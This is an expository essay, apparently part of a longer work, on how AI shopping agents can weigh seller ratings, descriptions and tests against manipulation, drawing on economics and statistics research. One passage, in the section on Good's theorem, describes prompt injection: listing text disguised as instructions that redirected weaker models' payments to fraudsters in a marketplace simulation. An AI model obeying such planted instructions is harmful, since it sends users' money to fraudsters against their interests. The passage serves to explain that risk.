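Among 100 listings, there is an 87% chance that at least one seller has enormously inflated their listing. When that happens, the agent picks such a listing almost entirely because of the inflation.

If the extreme sellers mostly sell knockoffs with an average quality of −1, the winner's quality falls towards −1 as the list grows. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a similar mathematical example, in which heavy-tailed errors are largest for the worst options and selection drives true value to its minimum. Gui and colleagues show that even with normally distributed errors, picking the top score from a long enough list is worse than picking at random if the errors vary most among bad options.

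### How likely are heavy tails?

Nobody seems to have measured how inflation is distributed across sellers. The closest evidence comes from reward models, AI systems that score other models' answers. The two that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared mostly light-tailed. Gui and colleagues checked 65 combinations of reward models and tasks. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of them, all of which involved writing code.

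These results may be too reassuring for shopping, because sellers try to fool the scorer and the models that produced the answers in both studies did not. Most of the gains from Allouah and colleagues' rewritten descriptions were negligible, but some exceeded 20 points of market share. The gains look more like a heavy tail than a normal distribution, though they come from a small number of products.

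The heaviness of the tail also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that picking the best of several candidates avoids the severe form of this failure when tails are only moderately heavy. With power-law tails, comparing more listings makes the problem worse. A formula in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) implies that if the chance of a gain above $x$ falls as $1/x^3$, comparing ten times as many options roughly doubles the typical size of the largest gain, whatever the starting number.

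El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide to how selective one can safely be under a power law. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the true goal, it isn't safe to be more selective than choosing the top 49% of options. Safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and an agent that buys one laptop out of several hundred is more selective than that. They assume that quality is bounded. In an example where quality also has a power-law tail, the harm starts only when the choice is much more selective.

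An agent could protect itself by comparing fewer listings. When 2% of listings are extremely inflated, an agent that has only seller scores does best by comparing about 15. Gui and colleagues tested a similar limit on reward models. In the six problem cases, the limit raised the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points compared with always picking the best of 32. But a shopping agent would have to draw its 15 listings at random, because if it took the first 15 shown, the marketplace's ranking would largely decide the purchase.

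### Capping what a seller's score can add

When the agent also has independent tests, capping seller scores works better than comparing fewer listings. Suppose the agent gives seller scores a quarter of the test's weight and counts any seller score above 3 as 3. A seller's score can then add at most 0.75 points to a listing's total.

| Rule for ten laptops | Ordinary inflation | With 2% extreme inflation |
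|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Tests plus a quarter of the seller score | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| The same, with seller scores capped at 3 | about 1.14 | about 1.14 |

When inflation is extreme, using the previously best weight is worse than ignoring seller scores. A smaller fixed weight would hardly help, because a weight small enough to neutralise 1,000 points of inflation would leave honest scores with almost no influence. The cap makes results about 0.01 worse when inflation is ordinary, but keeps nearly all the benefit of seller scores when it is extreme.

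A star rating stops at five, but the number of reviews or sales has no upper limit. The agent should apply a single cap to the combined effect of everything a seller controls. If it capped the rating, the sales count and the description separately, a seller that inflated all three would get three bonuses.

An agent can go further and disregard a score that is too high to believe. Suppose a laptop's test result is 1 and its seller score is 100. With fixed weights, the agent would estimate its quality at about 11.6, which neither source supports. If the agent instead assumes from the start that errors can be heavy-tailed, it relies on the more credible source when two sources conflict. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020) traces this solution to a 1973 paper by Dawid. Here the agent would use the test alone and estimate 0.5. With a cap, it would estimate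 0.78, so the seller would still benefit somewhat from an absurd score.

### Medians

With three or more signals, the agent can also take their median. Suppose each of the ten laptops has three signals, each with an error whose standard deviation is 1. Choosing by the average gives a quality of 1.33, and choosing by the median gives about 1.28. If 2% of sellers inflate one of their three signals enormously, the average drops to 1.09, while the median still gives about 1.27.

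The median protects the agent only if a seller controls fewer than half of the signals. If the signals are one magazine test and two scores that the seller controls, the seller can push the median as high as it likes by inflating both scores.

A seller who controls only one signal can sometimes move the median a long way. If half of the other signals are very low and half are very high, the remaining one determines which side the median falls on. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves that the median, like the average, doesn't strictly limit the influence of a single vote. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (2026) studies rules that limit each input's influence in proportion to its weight, but their results are slightly off even when the inputs agree. Tournesol, a platform that recommends online content, already uses such rules.

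### Shortlisting by independent evidence

Another defence is to let only independent evidence decide which laptops reach the final comparison. If the agent shortlists the two laptops with the best test results and buys the one with the higher seller score, it averages 1.06, with or without the 2% extreme inflation. If seller scores were pure noise, it would still average 0.90. But 1.06 is slightly below the 1.09 it would average using tests alone, because the final choice ignores which of the two laptops tested better. The agent should use both signals for that choice, with the seller score discounted and capped.

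Shortlisting is more useful if the agent can gather more evidence. Retesting all ten laptops would raise the average from 1.09 to 1.26. Retesting only the two with the best first results would raise it to about 1.20, roughly two thirds of the improvement with a fifth of the retests.

The main drawback of a shortlist based on tests is that it excludes every untested laptop. Suppose a marketplace lists 100 laptops and a magazine has tested ten of them, chosen without regard to quality. Buying the laptop with the best test result gives an average quality of 1.09. Buying the laptop with the highest seller score of all 100 gives 1.12 if inflation is ordinary, but only 0.15 if 2% of sellers inflate enormously.

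## What sellers do once they know the rule

A low weight on ratings and a strict bar for tests both work by changing what sellers find worth doing. They help the user only if sellers know the rule and expect the agent to stick to it. Sellers also set prices with the agent's rule in mind.

### Can an agent keep to its rule?

Software seems well suited to commitment. Ichihashi and Smolin (2023) argue in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Consumption* that algorithms can give consumers some ability to commit, which shifts bargaining power towards them.

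This is true of a rule written in ordinary code, such as a payment program that rejects anything above $1,000. A rule that exists only in a language model's behaviour can change whenever the provider updates the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a different row in its official release than in its preview. That change probably had nothing to do with sellers, but it shows that they can't rely on a model behaving the same way after an update.

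Providers also have a reason to change the rule on purpose, because ratings that an agent underweights become accurate enough to deserve more weight. A provider that tests new versions on recent purchases will find that one with more weight on ratings picks better laptops. The harm appears only after sellers respond, when it is hard to trace to the update.

Proof of what the agent is running could help. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) distinguishes proof of what a user authorised an agent to do from proof that a committed rule processed the declared inputs. With both, a seller could confirm that a refusal came from a fixed rule and wasn't a bargaining tactic. Neither shows that the agent valued the product correctly or that the provider will keep the rule next month.

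Sellers may not need formal proof that a buying agent is committed to its rule, since they can see which listings win. A rule that stays the same for a year is fairly convincing evidence.

### One model shared by millions of users

Suppose an agent buys only laptops that score above a hidden mark between 0 and 100. A seller that can list laptops with different scores tries one at 50. If it sells, the mark is lower, and the seller tries 25. Each attempt halves the range, so seven attempts locate the mark to within a point. When millions of users share one model, the seller then knows the mark for all of them. Seven attempts with a human shopper would reveal very little about the next customer, because each person has a different mark.

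Without waiting for customers, the seller can open its own account, send the agent shopping as often as it likes and watch which listing the agent picks. A consultant who has done this once can sell the results to thousands of sellers. Users' requests differ, which protects users a little, but sellers can exploit a weakness such as favouring the first acceptable result whatever the request, in almost all cases.

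People have tried to learn secret rules under much worse conditions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a German project that gathered data from volunteers to work out how the credit-scoring company SCHUFA rates people. In the paper's simulation, which used a single pass mark, people could estimate the mark almost perfectly from about 30 past decisions.

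### Keeping the rule secret

Ghalme and colleagues study a firm that designs its rule assuming people will know it, but then hides it. They define the *price of opacity* as the firm's error rate when people respond to their best guess at the rule, minus its error rate when people respond to the rule itself.

This loss can be large even when sellers guess well. Take the earlier example of a pass mark, where true scores range evenly from 50 to 90, the agent wants laptops that deserve at least 70, and any seller will add up to 15 points to make a sale. A public mark of 85 gives perfect results. Suppose the mark is still 85 but secret, and sellers believe it is 84. Sellers of good laptops with true scores below 84 add just enough points to reach 84, so those laptops fail. Laptops with true scores from 84 up to 85 also fail, because their sellers see no need to add anything. The agent rejects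 75% of the good laptops because of a one-point mistake. If sellers instead guess 86, it rejects only 5% of them.

Sellers that know they are guessing would reduce the damage by adding a safety margin. But in Ghalme and colleagues' simulation with one pass mark, secrecy raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when people had seen only a few decisions. When they had seen 100, their estimates were nearly exact, but the increase was still about 30 points.

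The researchers also used 20,222 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper, with simulated applicants who could alter six features, such as available credit. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 when they had 4,096. With few examples, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants whom the public rule would have approved. One simulated applicant would have got the loan by changing nothing, but almost all of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, altered her data and was turned down.

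Keeping a buying agent's rule secret mostly hurts sellers that lack data, however good their products are. A large seller can run thousands of trials and learn the rule anyway, but a small seller with a dozen sales a month can't.

In the Kenyan phone experiment, by contrast, the robust rule was more accurate when participants couldn't see the formula. The form of the rule may explain the difference. The app's payments rose gradually, so a near miss reduced the payment only slightly, and participants had only about a week to learn. Ghalme and colleagues also note that the price of opacity can be negative. An agent with a pass mark that sellers can study for months should probably publish it, while one with a gradual rule has less to lose from secrecy, at least until sellers work the rule out. Either agent can keep its user's priorities private.

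### Choosing at random

An agent can also tell sellers its rule but keep them uncertain by making some decisions at random. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example that is easily adapted to ratings. Suppose half of laptops are good and have five stars. The rest deserve four, but their sellers can buy a fifth for half of what a sale is worth. The agent can't require a higher rating, because five stars is the maximum. If it accepts only five-star laptops, every bad seller buys the fifth star, and half of the agent's decisions are wrong. No other fixed rule does better.

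Suppose the agent instead accepts every five-star laptop and a random half of the four-star ones. Buying a star now raises a bad seller's chance of a sale from 50% to 100%, but that gain only equals the cost of the star, so the seller doesn't buy one. With no stars bought, 75% of the agent's decisions are right.

Randomness also spares honest sellers the cost of inflating their own data. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, scores run from 1 to 100 and anyone with at least 50 is qualified. Raising a score by one point costs a third of the value of acceptance. Accepting everyone who reaches 52 separates the two groups perfectly, but qualified people with scores of 50 and 51 must spend two thirds and one third of that value to be accepted. Braverman and Garg prove that, under fairly general conditions on these costs, some rule that gives nobody a reason to inflate their score achieves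 the best possible accuracy after subtracting what qualified people spend on gaming.

Honest sellers lose sales instead. Under the gradual rule described earlier, the chance of a purchase rises from 0% at a score of 57.5 to 100% at 82.5. A laptop that deserves a score of exactly 70 therefore sells half the time, although the user would want it every time, and one that deserves 80 sells 90% of the time.

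Random rules are also hard to stick to, because when the ratings are honest, the agent has an incentive to buy only the good laptops. Braverman and Garg prove that this incentive exists for any random rule that is more accurate than every fixed one. It is stronger when several agents serve the same market.

They suggest blurring the data instead, because committing to a noisier signal is easier than ignoring useful information after seeing it. For example, a marketplace could add a small random amount to each rating before any agent sees it. The agent could then make the best choice it can from those ratings, without having to ignore any of what it sees.

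### The highest price to accept

Sellers' most direct response to a known rule is to change the price. Suppose a product is worth 1 to the user, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the seller knows its cost. An agent that accepts any price up to 1 never makes the user worse off, but every seller who knows this rule will charge 1, so the user gains nothing.

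If the agent commits to a maximum price $m$, sellers with a cost below $m$ charge $m$, and the others drop out. The user gains $1-m$ with probability $m$, so the average gain is $m(1-m)$.

| Highest price the agent accepts | Chance of a purchase | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.19 |

The best maximum is 0.5. At that maximum, the user gives up every purchase from sellers whose cost is between 0.5 and 1, although each would have benefited both sides at some price. Together, these lost trades would have been worth 0.125 on average, half of what the user gains from the rule.

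The lost trades also make the rule hard to keep. A seller with a cost of 0.6 might offer the product at 0.7. Accepting would gain the user 0.3, and refusing would gain nothing. But if the agent accepts, sellers with a cost of 0.1 will ask for 0.7 too.

If the agent knew the seller's exact cost, it could refuse every price above that cost and take the whole benefit for the user. Ichihashi and Smolin (2025) point out in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations* that this rule would be fragile, since even a tiny unexpected rise in cost would stop all trade.

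A maximum price can also block trades when the two sides value the product differently. In Xie's model, a seller's agent promises to leave the user a share of the product's value, and the buying agent demands a share, but each uses its own estimate of that value. Suppose both shares are 20%. If the seller's agent values a laptop at $1,000 and the buying agent values it at $950, the seller's agent offers it for $800, but the buying agent accepts at most $760. The trade fails, although both sides follow the same fairness rule and would have gained from trading.

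### Buying too little at high prices and too much at low ones

A seller often doesn't know what its product is worth to a particular user. Ichihashi and Smolin work out the best rule for the user in this case. Suppose the value $v$ and the cost $c$ are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller knows only $c$.

The obvious rule is to buy whenever the product is worth more than the price $p$. The buyer-optimal rule is to buy whenever

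$$\frac{1+v}{4} \ge p.$$

At a price of 0.4, the agent buys only if the product is worth at least 0.6, so it turns down some good deals. At 0.3, it buys anything worth at least 0.2, including some products worth less than their price. It never buys above 0.5. Sellers lose more customers by charging a high price and gain more by charging a low one, so they lower their prices.

| | Buy whenever value exceeds price | Buyer-optimal rule |
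|---|---|---|
| Price set by a seller with cost $c$ | $(1+c)/2$ | $(1+2c)/4$, if $c$ is below 0.5 |
| Chance of a purchase | 25% | 25% |
| User's average gain | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Seller's average profit | 0.083 | 0.042 |

Every seller that stays in the market charges 0.25 less. In this example, the agent makes the same number of purchases as before, but it now buys more from low-cost sellers and nothing from high-cost ones. The total gains of the buying and selling sides are swapped, so each side gets what the other got before.

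Users may find the rule hard to accept, because the agent will sometimes pay 0.3 for a product it has valued at only 0.2. A user who sees this will send the product back or change the settings. Ichihashi and Smolin offer an alternative that avoids such purchases. The agent tells the seller what the product is worth to the user and accepts only prices up to half that value. On average, the user and the seller do exactly as well as under the original rule.

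Telling a seller how much a product is worth to the user is normally a mistake, because if the agent buys whenever value exceeds price, the seller will charge the full value. The commitment to pay no more than half that value makes disclosure harmless on average, although disclosure raises prices for users who value the product highly and lowers them for those who value it less.

A provider that earns its money from sellers would be drawn to a very different rule, the one that is best for sellers. Under that rule, the agent recommends so generously that every worthwhile trade takes place, but sellers set prices that leave the user with zero gain on average.

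### Several sellers

With several sellers, the best rule still favours those with low costs, and the agent infers these costs from the sellers' prices. If costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ichihashi and Smolin's rule leads the agent to buy the product with the highest value minus *twice* its cost, or nothing if that is negative for every product. Suppose one laptop is worth 0.9 and costs 0.3 to make, while another is worth 0.7 and costs 0.15. The agent buys the second, because its value minus twice its cost is 0.4, against 0.3 for the first, even though the first would create more total benefit (0.6 against 0.55). Favouring the laptop that costs less to make in close cases puts downward pressure on both sellers' prices.

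If the sellers' products are equally good, the rule reduces to buying the cheapest one under a maximum price. If each product is worth 1 to the user and the sellers don't know each other's costs, standard auction theory gives these results.

| Number of sellers | User's average gain with no maximum below 1 | With a maximum of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.672 |

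Competition provides most of the benefit that a maximum price would otherwise provide. With five sellers, the maximum adds less than 1% to the user's gain, and the agent still buys nothing 3% of the time. A provider that struggles to commit to a maximum price could therefore focus on making the agent compare several real alternatives. Commitment matters most when a seller has no competition, either because the product has no close substitute or because the agent stops after one acceptable result.

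### When knowing less helps

An agent can also push prices down by limiting what it learns. Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, study a buyer who can't refuse a price below the product's expected value, but can decide in advance how much to learn about the product's value. The seller knows what kind of information the buyer will get, but not what it will reveal. Suppose the product costs nothing to supply and its value to the user is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

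| What the buyer learns about the value | Price | Chance of a purchase | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| Everything | 0.5 | 50% | 0.125 |
| The best partial information | about 0.2 | 100% | about 0.3 |

The best partial information gives the buyer a rough estimate of the product's value between 0.2 and 0.87. The estimates are spread so that any price in this range earns the seller the same profit, because each price increase loses just enough sales to cancel the extra income. The seller therefore gains nothing by charging more than 0.2. At that price the buyer always buys, even when the true value is lower.

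This argument for ignoring even perfectly accurate evidence depends on the seller knowing how little the buyer has learned. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) examines the case where the seller can't observe this. The buyer has the same partial information, but the seller charges about 0.715 and the buyer's average gain drops to about 0.04. The paper shows that markets approach this bad outcome when information is extremely cheap but not free. A buying agent would therefore lose by privately deciding to learn less.

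An agent that can commit to refusing high prices doesn't need to limit what it learns. In this example the seller's cost is known to be zero, so the agent could refuse any price noticeably above zero, and the user would gain almost the full 0.5. Knowing less helps mainly when an agent can control its information but can't stop itself from accepting a good deal.

### A more accurate buyer that leaves the user worse off

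Most tests of shopping agents use a fixed set of listings, so they can't show how sellers respond. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) measures both the agent's accuracy and the sellers' response in a simulated market with two sellers of a subscription. Each seller picks a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three ways to describe its fees. The description can make the total harder to work out, but never changes it. The buyer is Qwen3-8B, a small language model.

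Ning compares two aids for the buyer. With a *calculator*, the model turns each contract into an arithmetic expression, and ordinary software computes the totals and picks the better offer. With *verified totals*, the model receives the correct total for each contract and makes the choice itself. Ning recorded the buyer's choices for all 81 combinations of seller actions in 48 scenarios, then calculated in which combinations neither seller could gain by changing its action. When there were several such combinations, Ning reported the worst one for the consumer. Consumer surplus here is the value of the chosen service minus the payment and a small charge for computing.

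| | Calculator | Verified totals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices across all combinations | 84.00% | 68.57% |
| Consumer surplus after sellers respond, worst case | 32.92 | 53.06 |
| Markup the sellers choose | 4 | 0 |

The calculator is better at choosing from a fixed set of offers. Its average shortfall from the best choice is 8.22, against 13.23 with verified totals. Its worst 1% of decisions each lose at least 126, against 138, so a few disastrous errors don't explain the reversal. The reversal depends on which offers cause the errors. Sometimes the model left a charge out of its expression, so the software correctly calculated a total that was missing that charge. These errors made complicated descriptions profitable. Against a rival with a markup of 4, a seller with the same markup earned 28.23 with a moderately complicated description and 17.73 with a plain one. Cutting the markup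 to zero lowered the profit from 28.23 to 20.40. With verified totals and a plain description, the same cut raised profit from 31.87 to 34.20, because the lower price won enough extra sales.

Most of the consumer's gain comes out of the sellers' profit. Moving from the calculator to verified totals raises consumer surplus by 20.14 and lowers the sellers' combined profit by 14.51.

The reversal may not be reliable. When Ning calculated the sellers' choices from 32 scenarios and applied them unchanged to the other 16, verified totals led by 25.51, with a 95% interval from 10.69 to 42.08. But that interval treats the sellers' choices as certain. When Ning resampled the scenarios and recalculated those choices each time, the difference ranged from −13.32 to 33.77, so a different sample of contracts could have favoured the calculator. The totals were also free and always correct, whereas a real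 marketplace would have to pay someone to verify them. A stronger model would also probably misread fewer contracts.

The experiment shows that ranking agents by accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by how much users gain. Before release, a developer could test for this by letting simulated sellers adjust their prices and descriptions to each version of an agent. The developer would mainly check whether sellers can still profit from the agent's mistakes by charging high prices or using confusing terms.

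### When only some shoppers have agents

For years, sellers will face some shoppers who use AI assistants and some who don't. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulates a car rental market with 200 renters and six sellers, all played by language models. The sellers charge a daily rate and two fees that are easy to miss. One is for returning the car without enough fuel, which only the renter can avoid. The other is for a preselected add-on, which an assistant can cancel online. Half of the renters get an assistant, and the sellers can't tell which ones.

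When the sellers couldn't change anything, the assistants saved their users $13.7 per rental day. After the sellers adapted, the saving fell to $8.7, of which $5.0 came from lower bills and $3.7 from fewer days when a renter failed to get a car and had to take taxis. The sellers recovered about half of their lost fee revenue but had little effect on the saving from fewer failed bookings.

The sellers raised the daily rate by about $4.4 and cut the fees. This could have hurt renters without an assistant, who pay the higher rate and might still pay the fees, although they also save when a seller drops a fee. A simpler model run beforehand predicted that these renters would pay $3.6 more a day. In the 30 simulated markets, the change was $0.38, give or take $0.94, so any harm was too small to detect.

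The simulated renters read the fine print on about 83% of days, whereas in field tracking only 0.1% to 1% of people opened a licence agreement. Real sellers may therefore find hidden fees more profitable than the simulated sellers did, and be slower to drop them. Huang and Xiao also found that the effect on renters without an assistant ranged from a cost to a saving, depending on how the sellers set their fees.

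### Recommending or choosing

Whether the AI recommends products or makes the choice itself also affects prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products, of high, middle and low quality. People who compare two products pay too much attention to whichever difference stands out, price or quality. An AI assistant shows each user the two products that are truly best for them, while an AI agent picks the best one. Both consider all three products, but a shopper without AI sees only the two that the platform hosts.

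An accurate assistant can leave some users worse off. Suppose a user previously compared the high-quality laptop with the low-quality one and bought the high-quality one. The assistant now shows the high-quality laptop next to the mid-quality one. The high-quality laptop is still the best choice, and competition has made it cheaper. But its higher price stands out next to a laptop that is almost as good, so the user switches and loses more in quality than they save. Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. Users as a group can still gain from the assistant in the same market.

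An agent that chooses for the user avoids this mistake, but it can also raise prices. When shoppers pay too little attention to quality, the maker of the high-quality product can't charge for all of the extra quality. An agent that gives quality its full value lets the maker charge more. If the platform hosts the high-quality and middle-quality products, and the newly available cheap one is a poor substitute, both hosted products can become more expensive.

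## When ignoring beats discounting

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good showed that free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected payoff if the world doesn't react to how the reasoner uses it. Under those conditions, the reasoner gains nothing by ignoring evidence. An agent that ignores a seller's rating or description therefore needs a reason why this result doesn't apply.

### Why free information never hurts an ideal reasoner

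Suppose an agent can choose an action $a$ straight away, or first observe a signal $p$ at no cost. Write $P(h,p)$ for the probability that the world is in state $h$ and the agent observes $p$, and $u(a,h)$ for the value of the action in that state. Good's theorem is the inequality

$$\sum_p \max_a \sum_h P(h,p)\,u(a,h) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_p \sum_h P(h,p)\,u(a,h).$$

The left side is the expected payoff from observing a signal and then taking the best action for it. The right side is the expected payoff from the best single action without observing. The agent can still take that single action after any signal, so the best action for the signal is worth at least as much. Summing over all signals gives the inequality. The left side is strictly larger unless one action is best whatever the agent observes.

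In the earlier battery example, 30 of 100 laptops run for ten hours or more. The phrase "all-day battery" appears on 27 of those and on 21 of the other 70. Suppose a long-running laptop is worth +1 to the user and any other −1. An agent that doesn't read the listings should buy nothing. One that buys only laptops with the phrase gains 27 and loses 21, for an average gain of 0.06 per listing.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey as forerunners of the argument. Good also considered evidence that the reasoner already holds. Consulting one's own records is an observation, so the theorem favours using a listing the agent has already downloaded, as long as doing so uses negligible resources.

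### Three ways out of the theorem

Good's proof assumes that the source doesn't react to how the agent uses its information. Once sellers learn that the agent buys when a listing says "all-day battery", all 100 listings say it. An agent that still buys because of the phrase loses 0.40 per listing, while one that ignores it loses nothing.

In some games, information hurts even a perfect reasoner, because the other side behaves differently towards someone who is better informed. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) notes that this can happen even when the game has only one equilibrium both before and after the information arrives. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) constructs a game in which someone who thinks two possibilities equally likely expects a payoff of 1. A free experiment would lower that to about 0.77. The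 experiment has a 10 in 11 chance of leaving them 45% sure of one possibility, and a 1 in 11 chance of making them certain of it.

The theorem also assumes that the reader updates its beliefs correctly. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, cite a 1989 paper by John Geanakoplos showing that the theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value, forget things or indulge in wishful thinking. The observer in their own example has no such obvious fault. A clock has 60 unmarked positions, and the observer can read its hand only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, the observer can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the observer pays 60 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the number is even, and loses. If the number is even, the same reasoning leads to a losing bet on odd, so the observer would always save 60 cents by not looking.

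A sharper observer would work out that the hand must be in the middle of the three remaining positions. Ahmed and Salow's case depends on the observer not knowing exactly what evidence it has received, and they accept that philosophers dispute whether this is possible. But a shopping agent may well lack this knowledge if it can't tell how far a persuasive listing has shifted its estimate.

Finally, reading a product description may be costly or risky. Processing it costs almost nothing, but it can contain text disguised as instructions to the agent. In the Magentic Marketplace simulation, such text often redirected all of the weaker models' payments. If one description in 10,000 makes an agent send $1,000 to a fraudster, each description read costs an average of 10 cents. Reading 300 of them then costs an average of $30, which may be more than they are worth.

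### When a discount isn't large enough

The inflation model shows how much error a discount can tolerate. There the agent's loss is $(1-\beta)^2 + k^2\beta^4$ at weight $\beta$, and 1 if it ignores the scores. Frankel and Kartik note that a re-fitted weight always does better than ignoring, but that the naive weight of 1 may not. The same comparison works for any weight. Ignoring wins if

$$(1-\beta)^2 + k^2\beta^4 > 1, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad k^2 > \frac{2-\beta}{\beta^3}.$$

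This break-even condition is calculated from Frankel and Kartik's published formula but doesn't appear in their paper. It assumes, as the formula does here, that gaming ability is unrelated to quality.

| Weight on the seller's score | Manipulability $k$ for which it is the best weight | Manipulability above which ignoring is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.77 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.59 | 1 | 2.6 |
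| 0.33 | 3 | 6.7 |
| 0.16 | 10 | 21 |

A correct discount always beats ignoring in this model, but a discount set for weaker sellers can do worse than ignoring. If a developer picks the best weight for its estimate of $k$, the agent does better than ignoring as long as the true $k$ is no more than twice the estimate. A re-fitted weight is higher, which can reduce that limit to about 1.4 times the estimate.

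The margin is narrower if the worst sellers inflate the most. With a correlation of −0.5 between quality and gaming ability, discounting with the weight of 0.59 does worse than ignoring once $k$ exceeds about 2.1.

These comparisons concern a seller whose reward shrinks as the weight does. But when an agent chooses between laptops on seller scores alone, any positive weight gives the same ranking, so lowering the weight offers no protection. If the correlation is −0.5, if $k$ is above 2, and if sellers inflate as they would at full weight, a high score indicates a worse laptop, and the agent would do better choosing at random than picking the laptop with the top score.

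### When nobody knows how manipulable the data is

A developer might think it 90% likely that $k$ is 1 and 10% likely that it is 10. The average loss depends on the average of $k^2$, which comes mostly from the unlikely case. A weight of 0.59, which is best if $k$ is 1, gives an average loss of 1.49, which is worse than ignoring the scores. A weight of 0.32 is much better than either, with an average loss of 0.58.

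Planning for the worst case also leads to a small positive weight if the developer can name an upper limit on $k$. If $k$ is certainly no higher than 10, a weight of 0.16 guarantees a loss of at most 0.77. But if $k$ turns out to be 1, this cautious weight gives a loss of about 0.70, compared with 0.29 for the right weight. Worst-case planning requires a weight of zero only if $k$ has no upper limit, because the loss from any positive weight could then be unlimited.

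The argument for ignoring a signal is stronger when another signal can replace it. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies designers who can drop signals from a formula or shrink all the remaining weights with a single setting, a method called ridge regression. In one example, a signal predicts the outcome well, but the designer doesn't know how easily people can manipulate it. A second signal has a correlation of 0.98 with the first and is never easier to manipulate. On a scale where ignoring both signals gives an error of 1, the worst-case error is 0.240 if the designer keeps both and shrinks their weights, and 0.172 if the designer drops the uncertain signal and shrinks the other's weight.

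Dropping the uncertain signal works better there because one setting has to shrink both signals. With separate weights, the designer could put 0.15 on the uncertain signal and 0.66 on its substitute. By the paper's formula, this lowers the worst-case error to about 0.134, so even here a small weight is better than none. The figures don't carry over to shopping, because everyone in this model inflates by the same amount, which a buying agent could correct for by comparing each score with the average. But the limitation of a single setting may matter to a developer whose only control is a general instruction to be sceptical of sellers. If that instruction makes the agent doubt reliable figures as much as doubtful ones, removing the doubtful ones could work better.

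Manipulability alone is a poor reason to drop a signal. Kaur and colleagues examine Medicare Advantage, a US programme that pays private insurers more for patients with more recorded illnesses, which gives them a reason to record extra diagnoses. One proposal would exclude the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to this extra recording. In a simulation with 30 conditions, the researchers' method kept 25, including all those from the ten groups, and shrank their weights. After manipulation, its error was about 40% lower than that of ridge regression on all 30 conditions, and also lower than the error under the proposed exclusions. The simulation used artificial outcomes and known manipulation costs, so a real programme might gain less.

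### When anyone can write a perfect description

AI writing tools could push $k$ past the break-even point. If they make inflation three times as easy for every seller, and the relative differences in gaming ability stay the same, $k$ rises from 1 to 3. An agent that still gives the scores a weight of 0.59 would then be better off ignoring them.

They can also destroy a signal in a way the inflation model doesn't capture. A carefully written text may be informative because writing it takes effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short contracts. Before language models were common, an application one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because the paper estimates that its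 correlation with ability was 0.55. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the launch of the website's own AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between how tailored an application was and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, starting in the first month. It fell even for applications written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which ones had used it. An honest seller who writes every description by hand may lose credibility in the same way.

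This supports ignoring polished text, but only once it is no longer informative. Galdin and Silbert simulate a market in which employers lose this signal. The most able fifth of workers get hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, because everything else employers can see explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers still gain by less than 1%, because wages fall by 5%, which makes up for the weaker workers. Shoppers might similarly get worse products at lower prices, though a laptop buyer usually has better evidence than those employers had, such as specifications and tests.

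### Tests and rewards that leave the user no better off

When a seller designs its own test and the agent buys at the lowest acceptable probability, the user's average gain is zero, the same as if the agent had ignored the test. If checking the result takes any time or money, ignoring it is better. But committing to a higher threshold can be better than either when sellers are able to meet it, so a seller-designed test is usually a reason to raise the threshold.

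Another argument for zero weight is that sellers chasing a score can neglect what it doesn't measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1991 paper on workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Paying for the measured task can draw effort away from the others. In their most extreme case, a worker will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how to divide it between tasks. Even a tiny bonus for the measured task then attracts all the effort, so the employer should pay no bonus if the unmeasured task is essential.

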